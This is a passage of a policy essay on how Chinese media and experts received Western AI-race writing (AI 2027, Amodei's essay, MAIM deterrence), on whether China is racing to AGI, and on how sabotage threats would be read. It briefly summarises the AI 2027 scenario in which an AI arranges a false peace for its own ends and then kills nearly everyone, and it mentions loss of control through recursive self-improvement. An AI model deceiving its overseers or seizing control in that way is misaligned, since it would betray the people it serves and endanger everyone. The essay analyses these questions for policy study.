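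Duff places this last case at the heavy end of the scale. It is the shortest cut, but it may be the most misleading, because readers of a long translation, unlike readers of a summary, have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Duff found the rest of the essay intact, so readers would have seen Amodei's proposal to deny China advanced chips without the paragraph that best explains it, and might well find the proposal more hostile as a result.

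"Large state entities" changes the meaning differently. The phrase also covers the American government, so a reader could think Amodei was warning about Washington as much as Beijing.

Some omissions make a text less confrontational than the original. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) asked whether AI doom is a real risk or a "narrative trap" in *AI末日论* ("AI doom theory"), an April article in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. The article opens with the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world's governments and power grids and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to make room for solar panels and robot factories. In the original, Consensus-1 emerges from a false peace between the United States and China, which the two countries' AIs arrange for the AIs' own purposes. Zhang mentions neither the peace nor the rivalry.

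In Zhang's version of the more hopeful ending, countries put more resources into regulation and safety research. A Chinese official could agree with that, but would find it much harder to accept the original ending by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, in which a small American committee is in charge of the strongest AI. Zhang quotes the British journal *Nature*, however, and may have taken the story, including these changes, from there. Zhang also puts the catastrophe in 2035, five years later than the original, which suggests a second-hand source.

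Global Times' website republished the piece. Duff doesn't list it, so state media have given *AI 2027* somewhat more attention than the survey found.

### Who decided on the cuts

A general order from the state is the least likely explanation, because it would tend to produce similar cuts across outlets, and these cuts differ. More than two-fifths of Duff's sources mentioned the competition, and Zhihu even accepted its thread, including the comments about chips and Taiwan, as a trending post. An order to only the large news outlets is harder to rule out, since most people who wrote freely about the competition had tiny audiences.

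Both studies lean towards self-censorship as the explanation, and the euphemisms support that view. Someone who writes "East Big" for China, or presents a story about stolen AI as science fiction, wants to tell the story but worries about the consequences. A writer who found the subject dull would leave it out. But outsiders can rarely tell whether the caution came from the writer, an editor or a house rule. AI Era's article, for example, lists an editorial department as its editor, which doesn't show who shortened the timeline.

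Duff adds that readers of technology media may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. This could explain much of AI Era's timeline. But it can't explain why Wall Street News cut one paragraph from a nearly complete translation of a 20,000-word essay, since the cut saved readers very little. It also fits poorly with Zhihu, where the portrayal of China was one of the main things users wanted to argue about.

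That explanation is also hard to reconcile with Chinese coverage of a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the American senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Several Chinese sites ran a commentary that stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. A treaty between great powers is also geopolitics, so editors seem to be avoiding portrayals of China as the villain rather than geopolitics in general.

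Summaries from outside the mainland suggest what an editor might drop even without censorship. An English video from the summer of 2025, transcribed in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, keeps China's awakening, the theft and the failed American cyberattack. Its narrator adds that this "isn't about any one country being evil". A column for *Business Weekly* in Taiwan, which its author posted in the comments under the earlier study, mentions American limits on chip exports and warns governments against racing to outpace competitors, but leaves out both DeepCent and the theft. The column is only a few hundred words long. A short summary can therefore omit the Chinese part of the plot simply for lack of space, but that explanation is weak for a long article.

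Another commenter suggested a commercial motive for the omission. Chinese readers who are proud of their technology industry may see the talk of stolen AI as more "China bad" noise and stop reading, so an editor who wants to keep them has a reason to cut it, whatever the authorities think.

Copying makes the omissions look more systematic than they were. Several of the nine early items say *AI 2027* is 76 pages long, when it has 71, and they pick out the same milestones. If the writers copied the page count from each other, they probably copied the omissions too, so a dozen articles that leave out China may reflect only two or three decisions to do so.

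Fear of trouble best explains both the paragraph missing from Wall Street News and the phrase "large state entities". Caution, brevity or readers' tastes could each explain the choices in AI Era's timeline, and no evidence now public distinguishes between them.

### What the view counts leave open

The two studies seem to contradict each other on readership. The first calls engagement "low across the board", while Duff estimates over a million readers for the same text. Much of the difference comes from what they counted and when. The first study covered mainly the first four days and had no readership figures for AI Era's article on Sina Finance or The Paper. Over 99% of the views it could count came from the Zhihu thread, and 155,480 views in a few days is not low. Duff had another year of coverage to draw on. The larger estimate is probably closer for *AI 2027* as a whole, and the smaller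 figures fairly represent the readership of a blog post by an unknown author.

Neither study shows that any strategists were among these readers. Page views don't identify the reader, and someone who opens an article on both WeChat and Sina Finance counts twice. Strategists who study the United States are also the least likely to need a Chinese summary, because many of them read English and can access the original texts. The omissions matter more for officials, engineers and members of the public who rely on digests.

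Duff classifies 85% of the sources (about 52 of the 61) as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what the text said. One would expect the same of technology news anywhere. An editor who summarises Amodei neutrally may agree with him, disagree with him, or just need to fill a page quickly, so the figure gives little support to Duff's description of the coverage as sympathetic.

The tone of some pieces is better evidence of sympathy. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he wants to cut off China's supply of chips. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front wheels have already gone over a cliff. But on Tencent News, the blogger Liu Pangpang mocked *AI 2027*, calling it scare-mongering, though worth reading. At the point in the timeline where China wakes up, Liu asked whether it hadn't woken up ahead of schedule.

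### Censorship as an indicator

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests watching censorship for signs of what the Chinese government thinks about AGI. If the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the authorities would probably, according to the paper, block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and make it more uniform, and put out an official line. The lack of such changes may also be a sign, the paper adds. The *AI 2027* site remained open in China even though its scenario includes a coup against the Party and a democratic revolution, perhaps because officials did not yet consider the subject important.

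The site could be open in China for many reasons, so its availability is weak evidence about internal debate, even though censorship is easier to observe from abroad. One commenter pointed out that China's firewall works from a blacklist, and that even popular new sites may stay off it for months. Censors may never notice a long English document about AI. According to the study itself, they concentrate on material that could lead to street protests.

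An open site is only weak evidence that the government is unconcerned about AGI, because a concerned government would usually leave the site alone too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site like this stays open 95% of the time if the government is unconcerned and 80% of the time if it is concerned. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would, on finding the site open, lower the chance of a concerned government from 50% to 46%. Any other plausible numbers would also give a small change.

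A worried government might even prefer to keep it open. Another commenter thought sophisticated censors would distinguish between predicting a disaster and advocating one, and would want the Party's people to know what foreigners expect. Officials could also be taking AGI very seriously and discussing it only in private.

More censorship would also be hard to interpret. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as an economic engine. The government wants the technology to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Censors have taken down posts about autonomous-driving crashes, and state media have compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites. If articles about extinction began to disappear, the reason might be economic, and the officials responsible might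 have no view on superintelligence. Zhang's article shows that as late as April 2026 a state newspaper could describe an AI killing nearly everyone, though it went on to cite a survey in which only 3% of researchers worried about such risks.

The indicator also needs a baseline. Five of the nine early items on *AI 2027* (56%) mention the rivalry, and Duff's figure a year later is 60%. These figures don't suggest tighter control, but the two samples may share several items. Amodei's essay came out nine months after *AI 2027* and is very different from it, so its much lower figure of 18% is weak evidence of tighter control.

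Following the same outlets from one text to the next would be more informative. It would also be telling if articles that had been online for months were removed, or if outlets that don't copy from each other made identical cuts on the same day. Of the three signs proposed in the study, an official line is the hardest to mistake for an editor's caution. The September 2026 state media campaign on American calls to slow down is relevant to that sign.

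### What reaches Beijing

The Chinese versions mostly keep the warnings about AI's dangers but omit the AGI race. A reader of AI Era's timeline learns that people may be about to lose control of AI, and may reasonably conclude that Chinese companies should be careful. Duff thinks this is valuable even if the two governments never cooperate, because developers who have heard of the problem are less likely to cause it by accident. That seems right, and warning developers is probably the most useful thing these translations do.

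To coordinate, however, a reader also needs some reason to expect restraint from the Americans, and the cuts tend to remove those reasons because Western authors often put their offers next to their threats. An editor who drops a chapter to avoid trouble may drop an offer with it. Aschenbrenner proposes his deal with China in the chapter where he says the free world must prevail, and *AI 2027* puts its possible treaty in the same chapter as the plan to attack Chinese data centres.

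On Zhihu, where many users had evidently read the original, the opposite happened. For some of them the rivalry crowded out the warning.

The omissions can mislead the American authors too. Only about four of the Chinese articles on Amodei's essay in Duff's survey mentioned US-China competition at all. If Amodei hears that over a million people in China have read about the essay, he might wrongly assume that they know why he wants to keep advanced chips from their country. Duff expects Chinese experts in talks with foreigners to know Western ideas about AI risk already, so that both sides can move quickly to practical questions. That may be true for loss of control, but the Americans could find themselves defending export controls to some experts who have never seen the argument for them.

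## Whether Chinese experts accept that there is a race to AGI

An American text on the AI race, even fully translated, will mean little to a Chinese reader who doesn't believe there is a race to win. The argument for racing has three parts: AGI is near, the first country to reach it will gain lasting dominance, and governments should therefore hurry. Aschenbrenner accepts all three. Many Chinese experts accept one part and reject another. For example, a company founder may expect AGI within a few years but think rivals would soon copy it, so coming second would be only a small disadvantage.

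The claim about lasting dominance matters most for the American proposals, because a government that expects to catch up quickly has little reason to sabotage the country in the lead and would want a treaty only if it feared the technology itself.

### One sentence, two translations

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", meaning machines as intelligent as people, or as "general-purpose AI", meaning systems like ChatGPT. A reader who thinks China's leaders want the first may conclude that the race has begun, while a reader who thinks they want the second may conclude that there is no race. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025),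 a staged debate about China's ambitions, the believer and the sceptic both cite the Politburo's statement.

*People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later explained the term by contrasting general AI with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) takes this as support for the modest translation. But in the passage Chan quotes, the newspaper also calls general AI "strong AI" and says that it can apply what it knows to new cases, as people do. The newspaper's main example, a system that combines text, images and speech and uses them in new tasks, could be a better chatbot or a machine equal to a person, so the explanation doesn't settle which meaning was intended.

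The history of the term 通用人工智能 favours translating it as "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, was popularising as AGI. After studying thousands of Chinese documents, they think writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Yet a CSET translator chose "general purpose AI" for another document, explaining in a note that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. The same note refers readers to a report by Hannas and Chang. The translator may have different writers in mind than Hannas and Chang do, since a scientist at an AGI laboratory and a city official drafting a subsidy scheme can use the same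 term for different things.

Context often helps show what 通用人工智能 means. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used the English letters when he said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI". The *PLA Daily* essay on AGI and war also uses them. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that China's new Five-Year Plan treats 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so there the term can hardly mean just another large model. The article's author, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, concludes that the modest translation was safe for official texts in 2017 but no longer is.

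American readers might infer too much from even the ambitious translation, because a government can fund research on AGI without believing that AGI is near or that it matters who builds it first.

### Is the Chinese state racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort, and that talk of one served Western companies. A few months later, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. The main gap in this research is its coverage of China's military. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged having no view into the country's defence sector, according to the LessWrong post that translated the *PLA Daily* essay *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*.

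Chan reaches a similar conclusion and suggests three ways to test it. A government racing towards AGI would buy every advanced American chip it could, take over private data centres to pool their computing power, and keep its best models secret. Beijing has instead limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect its own chip industry, left data centres with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and promoted models that anyone can download.

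These tests are better evidence than policy language, because a government in a hurry would set itself back by failing them. But the results of two of them have other possible explanations. A government that expected a long race might refuse American chips to build up its own industry. The technology executive Alvin Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that Chinese companies release their models for commercial reasons. If so, open models are better evidence of the companies' aims than of Beijing's.

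The evidence that China is not pooling its computing power is harder to explain away. China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, companies and local governments had scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. The industry ministry listed AGI as a funding area alongside the metaverse, and the AGI projects it described would have data centres with just 1,024 processors. The best figure for the believer in the debate is a Bank of China programme worth a trillion yuan ($140 billion), but the bank is spreading that money over five years and across fields as different as robotics and new materials.

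Matthew Johnson argues the opposite in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). Johnson thinks the Party is pursuing a single strategy that spreads AI through the economy to bring growth and political support, and funds frontier research to give China a general intelligence of its own. On this view, a plan that focuses on factories and hospitals is not evidence against an AGI programme. Johnson and Chan rely on many of the same documents.

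| Document | Chan's reading | Johnson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Mentions AGI once, in passing | Made generalisable intelligence a core research target |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Hardly different from ordinary AI policy | First systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable |
| Xi Jinping's Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | No mention of AGI | "Tacit endorsement" of AGI as attainable |
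| AI+ plan, August 2025 | About applications, with no direct reference to AGI | Made applied AGI a national benchmark |

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* objects that Johnson relies on the term 通用人工智能 without dealing with its ambiguity, and that much of the evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. The objection is mostly right. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate 通用大模型, "general large models", with industry-specific models. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the phrase describes a kind of product companies already sold. The problem is worse for Xi's session and the AI+ plan, because Johnson has to infer AGI from phrases such as "win the advantage" and "intelligent agents". One participant in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's session thought it reflected a policy of spreading AI widely instead of backing "handpicked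 AGI champions".

Johnson's best reply is Hannas and Chang's finding that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 and the English "AGI" are interchangeable. This holds up well for research bodies. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two ministries, is meant to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which would be AGI. Johnson also has a point about the Beijing measures of 2023, which call for "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and systems modelled on the brain. That wording suggests officials meant something not yet available.

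The Chinese state pays for AGI research, as Johnson says, but there is little public evidence that it is racing. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at CSET, thinks it is in a different race. In his testimony to a commission of the US Congress, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Lohn said that American companies want the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China wants to "maximize reach". Chinese companies give away cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, which takes customers from American companies and weakens Washington's leverage as a supplier. Lohn noted that China had not bought any of the chips the United States had recently agreed to sell it. In September 2026, VandeHei drew the same contrast between American ambition and Chinese adoption in *Inside China's mind on AI*.

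Even if China is running a different race, it may still care about the frontier. Lohn warned that China now has stronger reasons to steal the best American models, which have become useful for finding weaknesses in software. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees with Chan that talk of a race oversimplifies. But he thinks that Americans often use it to justify policies they already want, while in China it is more "baked into" politics and the economy. Chan then describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of AI's importance but not fixed on AGI.

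### What founders, scientists and advisers believe

The three parts of the argument find support in different places.

| Group | AGI is near | The first gains lasting dominance | The state should race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders | Many expect AGI, but few give dates | Mostly no, because China can catch up | Little evidence |
| AI scientists | Divided, with many doubts about current methods | Little evidence | Little evidence |
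| Policy advisers and foreign-policy scholars | Mostly doubtful | Some doubt it openly | Most prefer wide adoption |
| Party leadership | No date given | Wants an "advantage" in AI, not clearly tied to AGI | No public sign of a crash programme |

Chinese founders can sound like their American counterparts. Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu, said its original goal was to explore what AGI is, and its founder Tang Jie has spoken of aiming "to lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who was also speaking to investors, said in 2025 that the industry considered AGI certain and that superintelligence that could improve itself would follow. ChinaTalk's introduction to *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a column by afra, called Wu's delivery sincere but said the company's rising share price probably explained more.

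The most detailed statement by any of them comes from a leaked 42-page transcript of a meeting that Liang held with DeepSeek's investors in May 2026. The transcript began to circulate in July. Yao Yun (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), found no public recording and no confirmation from DeepSeek. Software had produced the text without marking who was speaking. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the content to the reporters Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026) for *7300字干货版*, their digest of the transcript in a business newspaper.

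Liang Wenfeng was sure of reaching AGI as long as the team stayed together, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from a four-hour investor meeting. Liang described progress as a staircase, with reasoning in stages as the step for 2025 and agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as the step for 2026. Next comes continual learning, where a model keeps learning from experience as an employee does. After that, a model could develop its own successors, which Liang called a "gradual singularity". This is recursive self-improvement, but without the sudden leap in *AI 2027*. Robots would come last.

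Liang seems much less interested in dominance. In Li and Wen's digest, he says that if DeepSeek tried to keep the gains from AI to itself, history would abandon it. In Elsewhere's collection, he is content for DeepSeek to be one of many companies worth a trillion. According to Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. He thought that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones in China within the year, but added that this would not yet be AGI. These remarks are about a company, and Liang might feel differently about countries.

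Others have applied the idea to countries. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted in Beijing in January 2026. According to Chan, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said there that once somebody has proved a technical path, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, said much the same about the internet. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories also expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. A company that plans to follow American laboratories benefits when they keep advancing, so it has little commercial reason to welcome an American slowdown.

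The weak point of this argument is that AI might design its own successors, which electric cars and the internet did not do. A lag of 12 to 18 months could then grow, particularly for laboratories with much less computing power. At the same conference Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's model team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The American race texts argue that a lead in AI would compound in this way. Chinese speakers who appeal to past catch-ups haven't answered that argument, though the Americans haven't shown that such a lead would last.

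Many Chinese scientists doubt that AGI is close. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has forecast since 2015 that it will arrive around 2045. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad move in China towards robots and other physical systems as a path to AGI, whereas Americans rely more on language models. If intelligence has to develop through contact with the physical world, a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data centre is unlikely, and China's factories become an advantage. Qian suspects that people in each country imagine the kind of AGI their country is best placed to build, since the United States has the chips and China has the robot makers.

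Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. A commenter on ChinaTalk's debate who had experience of unofficial AI dialogues wrote that those dialogues suggested there were more sceptics than believers. One exception is Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In the article, Gao comes close to the American position but does not claim that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead.

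Hobbyists mostly use the word AGI as a label. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* (Qian, 2025) describes an online guide called "Way to AGI" that had attracted over two million visitors. Of its hundreds of documents, only two discussed AGI as a concept, and most of the rest were about using AI tools or making money from them. Counting how often Chinese people write "AGI" would therefore greatly overstate how many expect it.

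### What changed in the second half of 2026

Most of the evidence that China isn't racing dates from 2025 or early 2026. By September, Thompson, who had interviewed a dozen specialists, thought they were becoming less certain that China wasn't racing. The reasons included the DeepSeek transcript and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement. After Moonshot and Zhipu released strong new models, a later article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. The article blamed analysts for treating Beijing's interest in applications as proof that China didn't care about AGI, a complaint close to Johnson's.

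By November, company leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". It suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not superintelligence. That may be true of most, but Wu had been predicting superintelligence for a year.

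The same month, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival in a 智能爆发. This term is also ambiguous, since it can mean "intelligence explosion", the standard phrase for runaway self-improvement, or a looser "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing AI development, and the article may not reflect a change of policy.

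These statements bear mainly on whether AGI is near. Chinese companies are more confident that it is near than analysts reported in 2025, and a leading Party journal now discusses dangers that most official texts used to leave out. None of the statements endorses the idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others. Two months before the *Qiushi* article, Sheehan told Thompson that China's political leaders judge each development in AI without assuming that it leads to AGI. If those leaders come to fear an intelligence explosion without expecting the winner to dominate other countries, they will have a reason for restraint that many Americans lack.

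### Hype, lobbying or a trap

The fullest Chinese case against the race is *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at Renmin University's School of International Studies who often meets officials from several ministries. A university journal published it in September 2025, and the newsletter Sinification translated it. Di compares American companies to Daoists seeking immortality, and says they hope a language model will one day reach enlightenment and become a god. He compares Chinese AI to an old craftsman who gets better at one trade after another, in mines, ports and hospitals.

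Di suspects that AI's abilities follow a curve that approaches the singularity without ever reaching it. If so, he argues, the dream of superintelligence is a "dose of copium" (literally a placebo) for an American industry that China is overtaking. He also thinks investment has outpaced results. In his view, few well-known AI companies apart from Nvidia are likely to become profitable, and Nvidia and its customers support each other's valuations with debt and orders. Di expects the bubble to burst by 2030 and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

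Some of this is now outdated. Di cites companies that found programming with AI less efficient than programming by hand, but by April 2026 Lohn was describing a backlog of thousands of software vulnerabilities found with American AI. The financial argument may still hold, because a powerful technology can lose money for its investors.

Di dismisses the race to superintelligence but still wants China to compete hard in AI. He expects AI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did and to destroy jobs without replacing them. He wants China to treat the spread of its AI through other countries as a land grab, using subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure, and operating at a loss if necessary.

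Other Chinese sceptics are less systematic. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the best existing AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to build it. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu called AGI's advocates "delusional" in 2024, then said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

Ordinary Chinese readers often suspect that texts about an AGI race are lobbying. Some Zhihu users thought *AI 2027* was meant to sway American policy, and the Fudan University site's article on Anthropic pointed to the company's planned share sale. The developed versions of this argument come from outside China, though a Chinese analyst could quote them to dismiss a race text. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how American companies have invoked a Chinese threat to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Graylin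 adds that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are laboratories and investors who gain from the idea.

It is harder to find a Chinese author who calls the race a trap meant to make China waste its money. Zhang Jiaxin's "narrative trap" was about AI doom rather than spending. Li Yan of CICIR says that Washington is treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union. That comparison could suggest ruinous military spending, but her point is about technological rivalry in general. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, came closer when he said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have suspected a trap, or may just have thought the race a waste. It is plausible that Chinese strategists see the race as a trap, but nobody has shown that they do.

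These suspicions would lead to different responses. A reader who thinks superintelligence is hype would mostly dismiss an American text about it. One who suspects lobbying would focus less on the warnings than on what the author wants from Washington, often tighter export controls, and may come to read the text as a threat. A reader who fears a trap has reason to spend less, but also to distrust any American estimate of how near AGI is.

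Scepticism could even make one kind of agreement easier to sign, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it. But it would probably resist limits on the chips and general-purpose models that its factories and hospitals need, and a verified slowdown would have to include some of those limits. American negotiators could mistake the promise for a shared view of the danger, and discover the mistake only when they asked for inspections.

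## How writing on AI deterrence and sabotage is read

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which assumes that China would fear an American superintelligence enough to attack the project before it was finished. Many Chinese experts don't seem to have that fear. Few Chinese writers are known to have discussed MAIM itself, but more have written about related subjects. Two military academics asked whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, and several commentators reacted angrily to an American report that discussed bombing Chinese data centres.

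### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument when they answered its critics. It has five steps.

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that it might overpower all its rivals, including those with nuclear arms.
2. Rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
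3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. This could also end with nobody in control, which would endanger the leading state's allies as well as its enemies.
4. Rivals are able to interrupt the project. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, laboratories guard their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.
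5. A government that foresees sabotage has a reason not to make a bid for dominance, and a reason to accept inspections that would reassure the others.

MAIM is meant partly to describe the position the great powers are already in and partly to advise them. The advice is that states should explain which activities would provoke them, begin with mild interference and escalate slowly, and allow inspections. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that it looks like preparation for a breakout.

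China is currently the most likely saboteur because American companies are ahead in AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the deterrence argument with China as the saboteur and gives a probability for each step. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it succeeds, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

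The 70% is an outsider's guess about what Chinese leaders will come to believe. Delaney drew mainly on the original case for MAIM and on Western criticism of it, and expects China's awareness of the issue to grow as AI improves. If the figure were 30%, which might be closer to what Chinese policy advisers have written in public, the result would fall to about 11%. Neither number is well supported, but the comparison shows how much the theory depends on what Chinese leaders believe.

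### What a Chinese reader would have to believe

MAIM depends on Chinese readers believing that an American lead would be intolerable. But many Chinese founders and advisers expect to catch up quickly, or doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney lists both attitudes as reasons why China might not act, and warns that if the sceptics are wrong, an American superintelligence could take China by surprise.

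Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They answered critics who doubted that governments would have the foresight to act by arguing that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. They add that we "should assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert" as American ones. That is a sensible assumption for an American planner who wants to avoid surprises, but it isn't evidence about China. A Chinese analyst can follow American AI closely and still conclude that a one-year American lead would be bearable.

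The reader must also believe that sabotage would work. Delaney lists steps China might take, in order of severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and covert damage, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Next come assassinating researchers and launching missile strikes, and then nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Chinese leaders might reasonably expect the milder steps to achieve little, and fear retaliation for anything that could stop a determined American programme.

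Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argued that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on defences and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, since the threat would slow a Chinese or American programme without persuading either government to give it up.

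Finally, each side must be able to see the other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argued that poor visibility and sudden jumps in ability would make MAIM unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these problems could lead states to attack too early, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, even without MAIM. MAIM may not be the cause, but it still has to work as a deterrent despite the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to notice it, and hope that inspections will eventually replace spying.

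China may also be able to see more of American AI work than Americans can see of China's. American laboratories have poor security, as the MAIM paper stresses, while Western researchers who study Chinese AI admit that they can't see into China's defence sector. A Chinese planner might therefore be fairly confident of spotting an American bid for dominance and know that Americans could not be equally confident about China. The Americans would have more reason to act on a mistaken suspicion.

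Direct evidence about any of these beliefs is scarce. Calvin Duff's survey found only six Chinese sources on *Superintelligence Strategy*, including a discussion at a state-backed think tank. That discussion shows that MAIM reached at least one institution close to government, though people there may have discussed it in order to reject it. The survey is the best evidence on how China received MAIM, but it appeared in AI Frontiers, whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks, MAIM's lead author, according to the note under his essay with Khoja. The survey found that his paper drew less attention than the other three texts, so there is no sign that this connection biased it in his favor.

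### Deterrence and 威慑

The usual Chinese word for "deterrence" is 威慑 (*weishe*), which some Western specialists think has a wider meaning than the English word. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to stop an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which is meant to make an opponent do something. Dean Cheng argued in *Chinese Views on Deterrence* (2011) that 威慑 covers both. The best-known support for this is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They give 威慑 two tasks, dissuading an opponent from acting and persuading an opponent to act as the deterring side wishes.

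The word "deterrence" also has negative associations in China because, for much of the Cold War, Chinese officials condemned nuclear deterrence as a superpower's way of bullying countries without the bomb. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has described the purpose of China's own nuclear weapons as resisting coercion.

Not every Chinese text uses "deterrence" in the wider sense. The *PLA Daily* essay on AGI, written by two professors at the PLA's own university, defines deterrence as having enough capability to intimidate an adversary and prevent it from acting in certain ways. This is close to Schelling's narrower sense.

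Whether "deterrence" is read in the narrow or the wide sense can change what MAIM appears to offer China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a "deterrence regime" in which rivals respond with sabotage to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". In the narrow sense, the United States would leave China's data centres alone as long as China didn't try to dominate everyone else. China could comply by not starting such a bid, and could offer the United States the same terms. In the wide sense, the United States would damage China's AI programme unless China ran it as the Americans required. To comply, China might have to admit inspectors, halt research already under way, or leave data centres exposed, and the Americans would decide whether it had done enough.

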